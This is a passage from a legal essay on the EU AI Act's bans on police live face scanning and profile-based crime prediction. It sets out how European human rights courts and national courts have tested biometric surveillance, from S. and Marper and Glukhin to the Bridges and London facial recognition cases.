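# Strict Necessity in European Surveillance Law and the AI Act's Exceptions for Police

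## What do the AI Act's police exceptions allow, and which courts can test them?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. Most systems are subject to few or no requirements, while "high-risk" systems must meet detailed ones on matters such as testing, documentation and human oversight. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, two of which concern the police. Article 5(1)(h) bans live scanning of faces or other bodily traits to identify people in public places. Article 5(1)(d) bans predicting from a profile alone that a person will commit a crime.

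Neither ban is complete. The ban on live scanning has three exceptions, and a member state that wants to use them must pass its own law. That law must meet standards that two European courts developed before the AI Act, in cases about wiretaps, police databases and the bulk storage of phone records. The same courts can test how the police use live face scanning.

### What the ban on live scanning covers

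Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act bans the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification systems (live biometric identification) in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The ban applies only if all of these elements are present, and it exempts uses that are "strictly necessary" for one of three aims. The current wording appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up edition of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains the elements most fully, but the Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's own court can interpret the Act with authority.

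Biometric identification means comparing a person's physical or behavioural traits with a reference database, or watchlist, to find out who the person is. The trait is usually the face, but voice and gait also count. Verification, which checks that someone is who they claim to be, falls outside the ban. An airport e-gate does only this when it compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport.

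Whether a system is "remote" depends more on whether the person takes an active part than on distance. Cameras on the ceiling of a metro station are remote, while a ticket gate that passengers knowingly approach to have their faces read is not. The cameras are still remote if a sign announces them, because in the European Commission's view people have to step consciously in front of the device to count as taking an active part. Police body cameras can also be remote, for instance when officers film a demonstration of several hundred people without targeting anyone in particular.

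"Real-time" means that capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay. The definition includes short delays, so that the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. The Act does not say how many minutes count as significant, but the Commission proposes that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place. If the police scan everyone entering a concert, the use is real-time. If they record the entrance and search the footage after the concert for someone who committed an assault, the use is retrospective biometric identification, which Article 5 does not ban. If an officer secretly photographs someone with a phone and immediately runs the picture through a database, the ban may apply, depending on the circumstances.

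A publicly accessible space is any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, regardless of who owns it or whether entry requires a ticket. Shops, stadiums, trains, parks and doctors' offices all qualify. Online spaces, prisons and border control areas do not, and in principle workplaces that employees enter with a badge do not either. An airport's halls are publicly accessible even though its passport control area is not.

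Law enforcement covers preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime, carrying out sentences and preventing threats to public security. An activity qualifies because of its purpose, regardless of who carries it out. The ban therefore covers a transport company that scans passengers on police instructions and under police supervision, but not a bank that looks for fraudsters on its own behalf, although data protection law still applies to the bank.

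The ban also applies only to the use of such systems. Companies may still sell them in the EU, subject to the rules for high-risk AI, and a police force may own one that it has no power to use.

In Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), the legal scholars Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas criticise the Act's distinction between live and retrospective searches. They argue that retrospective searches may intrude more, since the police can draw on more footage and have longer to work through it. A person may be as likely to stay home from a protest for fear of being identified months later as for fear of being identified on the day. The argument has force, and the distinction does not bind judges who apply human rights law, who can treat a retrospective search as seriously as a live one if its effects are as serious.

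### The three permitted aims

One permitted aim is to find specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing persons. In the Commission's example, a kidnapper is about to move a child by car. The police may scan for the child, but they must define the area and period of the scan. The exception covers only searches for law enforcement purposes. Some states treat the search for a missing adult as an administrative matter when nobody suspects a crime, and Article 5 then does not govern the search.

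Another aim is to prevent a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a terrorist threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The terrorism test is looser, since a foreseeable attack need not be imminent.

The remaining aim is to locate or identify someone suspected of a crime, in order to investigate or prosecute them or carry out a sentence. The offence must appear in Annex II, a closed list of 16 that includes terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime, but not shoplifting. National law must also punish the offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

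Giannini and Tas object that the 16 offences have no common European definition, so the police could scan for a suspect in one country but not for someone suspected of the same conduct in another. They overstate the point a little, because EU directives set minimum definitions of terrorism and human trafficking. The objection holds for rape, because the member states failed to agree on a definition when they negotiated the 2024 directive on violence against women.

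For all three aims, Article 5(2) allows the police to use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". This condition is easy to meet when the police are searching for a kidnapped child, but much harder when they expect an attack and do not know who will carry it out. The wording of Article 5(2) contains no exception for terrorist threats, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a think tank's commentary, treats them as one. Meeting the condition does not settle whether the aim justifies scanning a whole crowd, and each use also requires prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

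### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) prohibits AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based "solely" on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. This ban covers selling a system for that purpose as well as using it, and has no list of permitted aims. A system that supports a human assessment stays lawful under this provision if the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), lists predictions about places, companies and administrative offences as also outside the ban. Much of what police forces call predictive policing consists of predictions about places.

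### No power without a national law

The three exceptions do not themselves authorise police to use live biometric identification. Article 5(5) provides that a member state "may decide" to allow it, fully or partially, within the limits of the Act. The European Commission interprets this to mean that the exceptions are not a legal basis and that police may not use the technology where a state has passed no law allowing it. A state that opts in must specify which of the three aims it accepts and for which Annex II offences. It must also set rules for how police request, obtain and use an authorisation, and who supervises the process, and notify the Commission of these rules within 30 days of adopting them. A state may be stricter than the Act, but it cannot add to the three aims.

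The Law Enforcement Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/680, contains the EU's data protection rules for police and criminal justice. Article 10 of the Directive lets the police process biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary, with appropriate safeguards, and only if the law authorises it, it protects someone's vital interests, or the person has manifestly made the data public. Recital 38 of the AI Act describes the Act's rules on live biometric identification as *lex specialis* to Article 10, meaning that they prevail over it as the more specific rules. Giannini and Tas feared that this might let the police get around the Directive in countries that had implemented it badly.

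The rest of the recital supports the opposite reading. It prevents police from relying on the grounds in Article 10 independently to justify live scanning, so they cannot argue that people who walk down a street have made their faces public. The AI Act is also not meant to provide a legal basis for processing the data, though the Verfassungsblog article accepts that a proper national law can fill this gap. Article 5(8) leaves prohibitions in other EU law in place. A use of live scanning can therefore meet every condition of Article 5 and still be unlawful.

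### What has applied since 2025, and what the 2026 amendments changed

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since then, live biometric identification by the police has been illegal in any member state without a law that meets the Act's conditions, apart from the special cases of Denmark and Ireland.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Its only changes to Article 5 were additions. Two new bans, which start on 2 December 2026, cover AI that produces realistic intimate images of a person without consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. The wording of points (d) and (h), and of the paragraphs on safeguards and national laws, is the same as in 2024.

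The Omnibus did delay the rules for high-risk systems, and this affects the police. Annex III lists remote biometric identification as high-risk, and the duties for systems on that list now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The delay also applies to Article 26(10), which governs police use of retrospective biometric identification. Until then, the Law Enforcement Directive and national law are the main rules governing police searches of recorded footage. Systems intended for public authorities that are already in service on 2 December 2027 have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly.

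The delay also leaves a gap in the rules on live scanning. Article 5(2), which already applies, allows the police to use it only if they have completed a fundamental rights impact assessment, but Article 27, which describes what the assessment must contain, is delayed. The sensible reading is that the police still have to complete one, since the condition is in Article 5 itself.

### Two courts and their texts

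The European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that now binds 46 states, including all EU members and the United Kingdom. Article 8 protects private life. A public authority may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law" and where "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several aims, including national security, public safety and the prevention of crime.

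The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in Luxembourg applies EU law, which binds the 27 member states. In surveillance cases it relies mainly on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Under Article 52(1), any limit on either right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to an objective of general interest. The CJEU also interprets the AI Act and the Law Enforcement Directive, including the words "strictly necessary" in Article 10 of the directive.

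Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, a Charter right that corresponds to a Convention right has the same meaning and scope, though EU law may protect people more. Strasbourg judgments therefore set a minimum level of protection in Luxembourg. The EU has never joined the Convention, so nobody can sue it in Strasbourg over the AI Act, but a person can challenge a state's conduct there.

Someone whose face the police have scanned at a railway station would start in a national court, because individuals have almost no direct access to the CJEU for such complaints. If the case depends on the meaning of the AI Act, the Directive or the Charter, the national court can refer a question to the CJEU, and a court of last instance normally must. The CJEU answers the question, and the national court then decides the case, setting aside any national rule that conflicts with the answer. The Commission can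 also take a state to the CJEU for breaching EU law. Only the CJEU can declare a provision of the AI Act invalid, for instance because an exception violates the Charter.

A person can apply to the ECtHR only after using the available national remedies, and must do so within four months of the final decision. The ECtHR can find a violation and award compensation. It cannot strike down a statute, but the state has to comply with the judgment, which often means changing the law. Since its *Bosphorus* judgment of 2005, the ECtHR has presumed that a state respects the Convention when it merely carries out a strict EU obligation. That presumption should be of little help to a government defending live biometric identification, because Article 5(5) leaves each state free not to allow it.

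### Where the AI Act stops

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act does apply if the police borrow an intelligence service's system to look for a robber. Terrorism is harder to classify because it is both a crime listed in Annex II and a classic threat to national security, and a government may be tempted to label it national security to face fewer conditions.

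The CJEU held in *Privacy International* (2020) that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable, but that case concerned duties that a state had imposed on telephone and internet companies. Where an intelligence service runs its own cameras, EU law may well not apply, and the remaining limits are the national constitution and the Convention. Article 8 of the Convention still applies when a state invokes national security, which is only one of the aims a state may use to justify an interference.

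Some of the AI Act's police rules do not bind Denmark, and they bind Ireland only in certain cases. The police bans rest on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's power to legislate on data protection, and both countries have treaty protocols that exempt them from some rules on police and criminal justice. According to the European Commission's online text of *Recital 41*, Denmark is not bound in police matters by Article 5(1)(d) and (h), the safeguards in Article 5(2) to (6) or the rule on retrospective identification. Danish police can therefore use live scanning without the opt-in that the Act requires elsewhere. Ireland's exemption is narrower. Under *Recital 40*, also on the Commission's site, it applies only where the underlying EU rules on police or judicial cooperation do not bind Ireland either, so whether Ireland is exempt can vary with the activity.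 Both countries are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, so their residents can bring complaints to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

### The order of the questions

The two courts use different texts, but they examine a surveillance power in much the same sequence.

1. Is there an interference? An interference is any state measure that limits a protected right. Its seriousness matters as well as its existence, because a graver interference needs a stronger justification and tighter control.
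2. Does the interference have a legal basis? There must be a law, and it must be foreseeable, meaning clear enough for people to know when and how the police may use the power against them. For live biometric identification this has to be the national law under Article 5(5).
3. Does it pursue a legitimate aim? Governments rarely lose here, as fighting crime nearly always qualifies. The AI Act is stricter than either court's text, since it accepts three aims and no others.
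4. Is it necessary? The courts compare what the measure achieves with what it costs the people affected, and ask whether something less intrusive would do. For biometric data the Law Enforcement Directive requires *strict* necessity.
5. Are there adequate safeguards against abuse? These include independent approval, time limits, deletion of data, supervision and a remedy for the person affected.

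The steps can overlap. The ECtHR often examines safeguards together with the legal basis, reasoning that a secret power without independent control leaves people unprotected however clearly a statute describes it. The CJEU tends to treat safeguards as part of necessity. The order still matters because a court that finds the legal basis defective will often stop there, so a government can lose a case over a vague statute without learning whether a precise one would have been upheld.

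## How serious an interference is a face scan in a public place?

The more serious an interference is, the more the courts demand of the state. The ECtHR adjusts its demands partly through the "margin of appreciation", the freedom it leaves national authorities to balance the competing interests themselves. The margin is narrower when a measure touches an important part of a person's identity, and narrower still when most other European states have set tighter limits. Governments therefore tend to argue that a measure is not an interference or, failing that, is only a slight one. The United Kingdom has made both arguments about biometric data.

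The seriousness of a face scan depends partly on how the police process the image. In *The EU regulation on the use of biometrics in law enforcement*, the legal scholar Jasserand (2025) explains that a camera captures an image, and software finds the faces in it, improves the picture and extracts the features of each face. The software turns those features into a template, a mathematical representation of the face, and compares it with stored templates. On her account, an ordinary photograph is not biometric data under the Law Enforcement Directive until someone processes it for facial recognition. The law treats a plain street camera differently from one connected to this software, even though passers-by cannot tell which is which.

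### From fingerprints to faces

Between 1973 and 1996 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened applications to the European Court of Human Rights, rejected several complaints about police photographs because it considered them too minor to interfere with private life. One complaint came from Friedl, whom Austrian police had photographed at a demonstration. As the Court later recalled in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the Commission gave special weight to the fact that the police had not entered the pictures in a data-processing system or used one to identify anybody. That reasoning no longer applies once police process the pictures by computer.

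In *S. and Marper*, the police had arrested S., a minor, for attempted robbery, and Marper for harassing his partner. A court acquitted S., and the case against Marper ended without a trial, but English law let the police keep their fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles indefinitely. The European Court of Human Rights held that merely storing data about a person's private life is an interference, whether or not anyone uses the data afterwards. It rejected the government's argument that keeping the records had no real effect on either of them unless the records later matched a crime scene. Fingerprints hold less information than DNA, but the court found that keeping them is also an interference because they identify a person precisely. The court also thought it reasonable for people to worry about future uses of their data that nobody could yet predict.

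According to the government, the database held about 181,000 profiles that the police would have had to destroy under the rules before 2001. Police had linked 8,251 of them to crime scenes, in cases involving 13,079 offences, including 109 murders. The court accepted that the larger database had helped to solve crimes, although the figures did not show how many convictions depended on it. It still found a violation, because the police could keep the data of anyone arrested for almost any offence, whatever their age, with no time limit and no independent review. The police also treated unconvicted people like convicted offenders. In the court's view, the protection of private life would weaken unacceptably if states could use modern techniques "at any cost".

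In the *Case of Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights had "no doubt" that taking and keeping Mr Gaughran's photograph was an interference. Police had stopped him at a checkpoint in County Armagh, Northern Ireland, and arrested him on suspicion of drink-driving, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Strasbourg Court rules against UK on police retention of data* (2020) recounts. After his conviction they kept his photograph, fingerprints and DNA profile indefinitely. The UK Supreme Court found this proportionate, partly because the photograph was on a local database that could not match faces. By the time the case reached Strasbourg, officers could upload such pictures to the Police National Database, which had facial recognition software. The European Court found a violation because the police kept all three regardless of how serious the offence was, and because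 Gaughran had no real chance of getting them deleted.

*Gaughran* has limits as a precedent. The British government conceded that there was an interference, though "at a very low level", so nobody argued over whether there was one. The European Court of Human Rights also left states slightly more freedom with photographs and fingerprints than with DNA, which can reveal who a person's relatives are. The judgment does establish that how serious it is to keep a police photograph depends on what software can do with it, and that a national ruling can become outdated when the software improves.

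### Glukhin v. Russia

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist whom the authorities had charged with repeatedly breaking the rules on public events. The figure held a banner protesting that Kotov faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Glukhin was alone and caused no disruption.

A police anti-extremism unit monitoring the internet found photographs and a video of Nikolay Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. They did not reveal who he was, but in less than two days the police had his name and home address. They also collected footage from metro cameras. On the morning of 30 August officers went to his home, but he was not there. About an hour later the police arrested him at a metro station. He said they told him there that facial recognition cameras had identified him. By then Moscow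 had been fitting its cameras with live facial recognition for two years.

A district court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros. Russian law allows a solo demonstration without notice unless the protester uses a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the judge decided that the cardboard figure was one because it had a prop. An appeal court upheld the fine.

In the *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the first time on police use of facial recognition to find someone. Glukhin had no document showing that the police had used it on him, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell the person concerned. When the court asked about his allegations, the government neither denied using facial recognition nor explained how else officers could have identified him so quickly. But it cited a decree on metro cameras that can detect and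 identify "target persons", which the court took as an implicit admission. The court also noted public reports of many similar cases, and accepted that the police had used the technology on Glukhin twice, to identify him from the Telegram pictures and then to locate him in the metro.

The legal scholars Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, call this easing of the burden of proof an important achievement. It is, but it may not help applicants in many other cases. The European Court of Human Rights limited the inference to the particular circumstances of the case, and Russia had stopped communicating with the court in March 2022. The inference will be harder to obtain against a government that answers questions and produces plausible records.

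The court found two violations. The fine breached Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression, because the authorities had punished a peaceful protest solely over missing paperwork. The use of facial recognition breached Article 8. The court had "strong doubts" that Russian law was precise enough, but it decided the case on necessity. It called the police measures "particularly intrusive", and more so because the data revealed Glukhin's political opinions. Any use of facial recognition required a high level of justification, and live use required "the highest level". A minor administrative offence that involved no violence, damage or danger to anyone did not justify using it. The court ordered Russia to pay Glukhin 9,800 euros in damages and 6,400 euros in costs.

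Gialuz (2026), a professor of criminal procedure at Genoa, cited this standard to the Italian parliament in July 2026 and compared live scanning to intercepting communications, since in both cases the police capture data as it is produced. If the comparison is right, the demanding case law on wiretaps is the natural model for face scanning.

### What Glukhin left undecided

In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights expressly declined to say whether facial recognition can in general be justified under the Convention. It acknowledged that fighting organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern techniques. Its broadest statement, that the technology was incompatible with the values of a democratic society, covers only its use against someone exercising freedom of expression. Cocito (2024) therefore wrote in the heading of her commentary that the court considered the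 technology highly intrusive "but not inconsistent with fundamental rights".

The court also did not say which crimes are serious enough to justify a face scan. A state that scans for a murderer under the AI Act's exceptions would have a far stronger case than Russia had, but *Glukhin* is little help in predicting the result. Intermediate cases are harder to judge. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez ask whether property crime could ever be enough, and the judgment contains no answer.

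They also see an "elephant in the room". The court wanted the law to specify which categories of people the police may target, but a live system has to scan everyone who walks past to find anyone. On 30 August 2019 the cameras that located Glukhin must have scanned other passengers too. None of them was a party to the case, and the court did not discuss whether the police had interfered with their rights.

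### The passer-by who does not match

Suppose the police scan a station for one murder suspect. When a commuter walks past, the system compares her face with the watchlist, finds no match and deletes the template of her face within a second. No officer looks at her, and she never learns of the scan.

There is a reasonable argument that the scan is not an interference. Anyone in the station can see her face, and an officer holding a photograph of the suspect could lawfully look at her too. The ECtHR has long accepted that watching people in public with a camera that does not record is not in itself an interference. In those cases, concerns about private life arise once somebody makes a systematic or permanent record, and here no record survives. *S. and Marper* does not clearly help her, because the police in that case had kept the data. She may also be unable to prove that she was scanned.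 In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, the English case on live scanning in Wales, the police objected that the claimant could not show that their cameras had captured his face.

A face scan goes further than an officer watching a crowd through an ordinary camera, because the software measures each face and checks it against a list. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in its 2023 guidelines on police facial recognition that processing biometric data is always a serious interference, even if the police find no match and delete the template immediately. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the European Court of Human Rights reproduced the passage in *Glukhin* among the relevant international material without adopting it.

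The fullest judicial treatment of this question comes from a case about number-plate scanning. Bavarian police used hidden devices to read the plates of passing vehicles and check them against wanted lists. If there was no match, the system deleted the data at once. A driver who regularly used Bavarian motorways sued, and Germany's highest administrative court held that the police had not interfered with his rights. That was a fair reading of the law, since the Federal Constitutional Court had said much the same about unmatched plates in 2008.

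In *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), the Federal Constitutional Court abandoned its earlier view by five votes to two. The majority reasoned from the purpose of the measure. The police do not pick up unmatched plates by accident, because they need to read every plate to find the wanted one. They therefore have a specific interest in each driver, who is in effect checked and may continue unhindered only because the plate is not on the list. The judges held that people in a free society should be able to move about without the state arbitrarily registering their movements and without having to prove that they are law-abiding. They distinguished speed cameras, which record personal data only after a driver has broken the limit.

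The court considered the interference less serious because plates are public, lead to a person only indirectly, and are checked in seconds without leaving a trace for most drivers. But the police also covertly checked large numbers of people who had given no cause for it, which made the interference more serious. On balance the court gave it "considerable weight", so the police could use the technique only to protect interests of at least considerable weight, such as life, liberty or major material assets. Part of the Bavarian law failed because it allowed scanning to avert any danger at all.

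Scanning faces is harder to defend than scanning number plates on nearly every one of these points. The Federal Constitutional Court contrasted number plates with "highly personal features" such as a face. A driver can avoid a plate scan by leaving the car at home, which is not possible with a face. The Cambridge chapter *Facial recognition technologies in the public sector* therefore derives guidelines for facial recognition from the ruling, on the grounds that what holds for plates must hold all the more for faces. The ruling applies the German constitution and does not bind the ECtHR or the CJEU, but either court could adopt its reasoning, which does not depend on anything peculiar to German law.

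Any interference with the commuter alone is certainly brief, but the German judges held that a scanning measure has to be assessed as a whole, whatever the result for a particular person, and this seems right. The police decide to scan before they know who will match, so they have to justify scanning everyone. On that view, checking tens of thousands of faces to find one suspect is a serious measure even if it affects each person very little. Immediate deletion still counts in the state's favour, and a law that let the police keep unmatched templates would be much harder to justify.

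### The chilling effect on protest

A chilling effect occurs when people give up something lawful because they fear the consequences. Under this legal argument, someone who stays away from a demonstration for fear of the cameras is harmed even if nobody scanned them, and the harm concerns freedom of expression and assembly as well as private life. In *Glukhin*, the European Court of Human Rights wrote that using facial recognition to identify and arrest peaceful protesters "could have a chilling effect", and it did not require proof that anyone had stayed at home.

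The evidence before the court was only suggestive. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights reported in 2020 that many people feel discouraged from demonstrating when they fear identification, and recommended that states never use facial recognition to identify peaceful protesters. OVD-Info, an independent Russian human rights media project, counted 219 detentions in 2018 that took place after protests had ended, most of them isolated cases. It found that such detentions became widespread from 2020 and attributed the increase to facial recognition and the monitoring of social networks. Police took people from their workplaces and university classes, and one from a school lesson. In some cases they brought charges more than six months after the event.

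These reports show that Russian protesters had good reason to be afraid. They do not measure how many stopped protesting, which would be difficult because people who stay at home leave no record. They also do not separate the effect of the cameras from that of fines and prison sentences. Courts are entitled to act on a plausible risk, but the argument is more persuasive where the police have used the technology against protesters than where a government is only searching for a kidnapper.

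Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that scanning number plates at a checkpoint on the way to a demonstration interferes with freedom of assembly, but allowed it where the police have specific indications that people will commit offences at that assembly. In that situation, the scans help to protect the demonstration itself.

Hungary's law of March 2025 is much closer to *Glukhin*. As Jasserand describes it, the law bans assemblies that conflict with the country's child protection act, allows fines for people who attend events such as Pride marches, and relies on the camera network to identify them. She notes that it was unclear whether the police would identify people live or afterwards. That difference could decide whether the AI Act's ban on live scanning applies, but it matters less under the Convention, because the ECtHR found that identifying Glukhin from the Telegram pictures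 was unjustified before it considered the live search.

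## How precise must the law be before police may use such a system?

The ECtHR reads "in accordance with the law" in Article 8 of the Convention as requiring a law that people can find and that is foreseeable. A law is foreseeable if it is clear enough to show when and how the police may use a power.

A foreseeable law usually helps people plan, as a speed limit does for drivers, but a surveillance law cannot warn a suspect that the police are about to tap his phone, because he would stop using it. The European Court of Human Rights faced this problem in *Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984), which concerned an antiques dealer whose calls the police had intercepted. It confirmed in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) that the law does not have to warn the target, but must tell the public in what circumstances and on what conditions the authorities may intercept calls. Officials who act in secret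 face little outside criticism, so precise rules mainly serve to stop them from using the power as they please.

### The minimum contents of a surveillance law

In *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), a journalist and a man who took phone messages for her in Uruguay complained about a German law that let the foreign intelligence service search international calls for catchwords. The ECtHR listed six things that a law on interception must set out:

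1. the kinds of offence that can lead to interception
2. the categories of people whose calls the authorities may intercept
3. a limit on how long interception may last
4. the procedure for examining, using and storing the data
5. the precautions for passing the data to others
6. the circumstances in which the authorities may or must erase the recordings.

The German law contained all six, and the court rejected the complaint as manifestly ill-founded. The list is demanding, but a law can meet it and still allow searches of the calls of people who are not suspected of anything.

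Russia's law did not meet this standard. In 2003 Roman Zakharov, a magazine editor who led the St Petersburg branch of a press freedom monitoring group, sued three mobile phone companies for installing equipment that gave the security service direct access to their customers' calls. The Russian courts dismissed his claim because he could not prove that anyone had listened to him. The Grand Chamber, the panel of 17 judges that hears the ECtHR's most important cases, agreed to consider his complaint. It reasoned that the law's existence was itself an interference, because the law could affect anyone with a mobile phone and Russia offered no effective way to find out whether it had. The judges unanimously found a violation of Article 8.

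The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Russian law made clear which offences could lead to interception, but noted that the range was very wide and even included pickpocketing. The police could also intercept the calls of anyone who might have information about an offence, and no law or judgment explained who that was. Other grounds were even vaguer. For example, the authorities could intercept calls because of events endangering Russia's economic or ecological security, and the court observed that nothing in Russian law defined such events. The time limits were mostly clear, but the rules on deletion were inadequate because the authorities could keep plainly irrelevant recordings for six months. The court also criticised the weakness of judicial approval, supervision and remedies, and treated these failings as part of the same question of whether the law was good enough.

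### What a law on live biometric identification has to specify

In *Glukhin*, the ECtHR applied this approach to facial recognition, requiring detailed rules on its scope and use and especially strong safeguards for live searches. The court did not set out a new list of requirements, so the table below adapts the *Weber* list to live biometric identification. Its last column shows how far the AI Act already covers each item.

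| Item | What national law has to settle | What the AI Act settles |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | Which of the three permitted aims justify a scan, and which offences | The maximum: three aims and the 16 offences in Annex II |
| People on the watchlist | Who may be on it, and how strong the suspicion must be | The police may only confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual" |
| Places | What must connect the place with the person sought, and how large the area may be | There must be geographic limits, but the Act sets none |
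| Duration | The longest permitted scan, and the conditions for renewing it | There must be time limits, but the Act sets none |
| Reference images | Which databases the police may draw on, for example custody or passport photographs | The database must suit the use, according to a recital |
| Match threshold | Who sets it, who tests it, and what officers must check before they act on a match | No figure, but no decision with adverse legal effects may rest on the system's output alone |
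| Deletion | How soon the police must delete unmatched faces, matches and the watchlist | The police must delete the results if a court or authority refuses authorisation |

Most rows follow directly from *Weber*. The row on places does not, because a wiretap is tied to a phone line and a camera to a location. The AI Act requires geographic limits, and the English Court of Appeal had already treated location as essential. *Weber*'s rule on passing data to others carries over unchanged.

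The case law gives less support to requiring that the law specify the reference images and the match threshold. In the English litigation described below, the judges disagreed with the claimant that the law must specify where watchlist images come from. The judges at first instance also thought the law need not fix the software's sensitivity settings. The argument about images is stronger for an EU state, because Article 8(2) of the Law Enforcement Directive requires national law to specify which personal data the police will process.

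The match threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match, affects how many innocent people officers stop. The National Physical Laboratory tested the London police's software in 2023 at a threshold of 0.6. The system wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 with 10,000 people on the watchlist, and about one in 60,000 with 1,000 people on it. If the law leaves both the threshold and the size of the watchlist to the police, they also decide how many passers-by the system wrongly flags.

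### R (Bridges) v South Wales Police

The Court of Appeal of England and Wales was the first appeal court to apply the foreseeability test to live face scanning, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The case concerned a trial in which the force mounted cameras on vans and poles at about 50 events. The system could scan 50 faces a second, and the police may have scanned around 500,000 in 2017 and 2018. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said the cameras had captured his image twice.

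On 21 December 2017, police parked a van in Queen Street, a busy shopping street in Cardiff, and ran the system from 8 am to 4 pm. They were looking for one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 other suspects, in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The software produced ten possible matches, of which eight were right and two were wrong, and police made two arrests.

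On 27 March 2018, the police pointed the cameras at the entrance to a defence trade fair, where protesters had caused damage and made hoax bomb calls in earlier years. The system correctly matched one person, who had made a bomb threat at the same event the year before. It produced no false alerts, and the police made no arrests.

The Divisional Court dismissed Bridges's claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision on foreseeability. It accepted that the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise the law must be, and placed live scanning somewhere between taking photographs in public and storing fingerprints and DNA. The police could rely on the Data Protection Act 2018, a national code of practice on surveillance cameras, and their own published policies. The court found that together these left individual officers too much discretion over who could be put on a watchlist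 and where the cameras could be used.

One question was who could be on the watchlist. The police documents mentioned suspects, people wanted on warrants and vulnerable people, which the judges considered objective categories. But one document added "other persons where intelligence is required", which the judges thought could cover anyone of interest to the police. The other question was where the police could scan. The documents recorded only that the police had tested the system at all kinds of events, including concerts and events in indoor arenas. The judges pointed out that this described past practice and did not limit future use. Nor did the documents require the police to believe that someone on the watchlist would be there.

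The judges were satisfied with the deletion of unmatched faces. They called automatic and almost instantaneous deletion "crucial" to the system, and said it should be a legal requirement as well as a feature of the software. They did not require an Act of Parliament, since a police force's own policy can count as law under Article 8 if the force publishes it.

Bridges also lost his argument that the two scans were disproportionate. The judges did not have to decide this point, because a measure without a proper legal basis is unlawful whatever its benefits. They agreed with the Divisional Court that the police had scanned openly, for a limited time and in a limited area, and that the effect on Bridges was negligible because the system had discarded his data at once. He replied that the court should count everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges answered that a negligible effect does not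 gain weight because other people experience it too.

This reasoning conflicts with the German number-plate ruling, in which the judges assessed the scanning measure as a whole. But Bridges had complained about two particular scans, and the Court of Appeal accepted that a court might have to consider everyone affected if the challenge were to a general policy or a statute. An EU country's law on live biometric identification would be such a statute, so *Bridges* is weak support for a government defending one.

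The case also depended on the police scanning openly. The claimant relied on a CJEU judgment on phone records that required prior review by a court or independent body. The Court of Appeal distinguished it partly because that judgment concerned covert surveillance. But the judges also thought it reasonable to suppose that many of the people scanned did not know about it. A poster beside a van gives passers-by little chance to plan a different route, so a scan is closer to a wiretap than it first appears.

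### The challenge to the London police's policy

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), two High Court judges upheld the facial recognition policy of London's Metropolitan Police. The claimants were Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence. On 23 February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Thompson's face with a photograph of his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

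The police paid Thompson a settlement and replaced their policy in September 2024, and the claimants then challenged the new version. The new policy covers the two questions from *Bridges* and a third, why the police are scanning. They may scan only at a crime or missing-person hotspot, to protect national infrastructure or a public event under threat, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. A crime hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across whose crime rate, or rise in crime, is in the top quarter for its police district. The policy sets out who may be on the watchlist in each case, and a senior officer must find each use proportionate.

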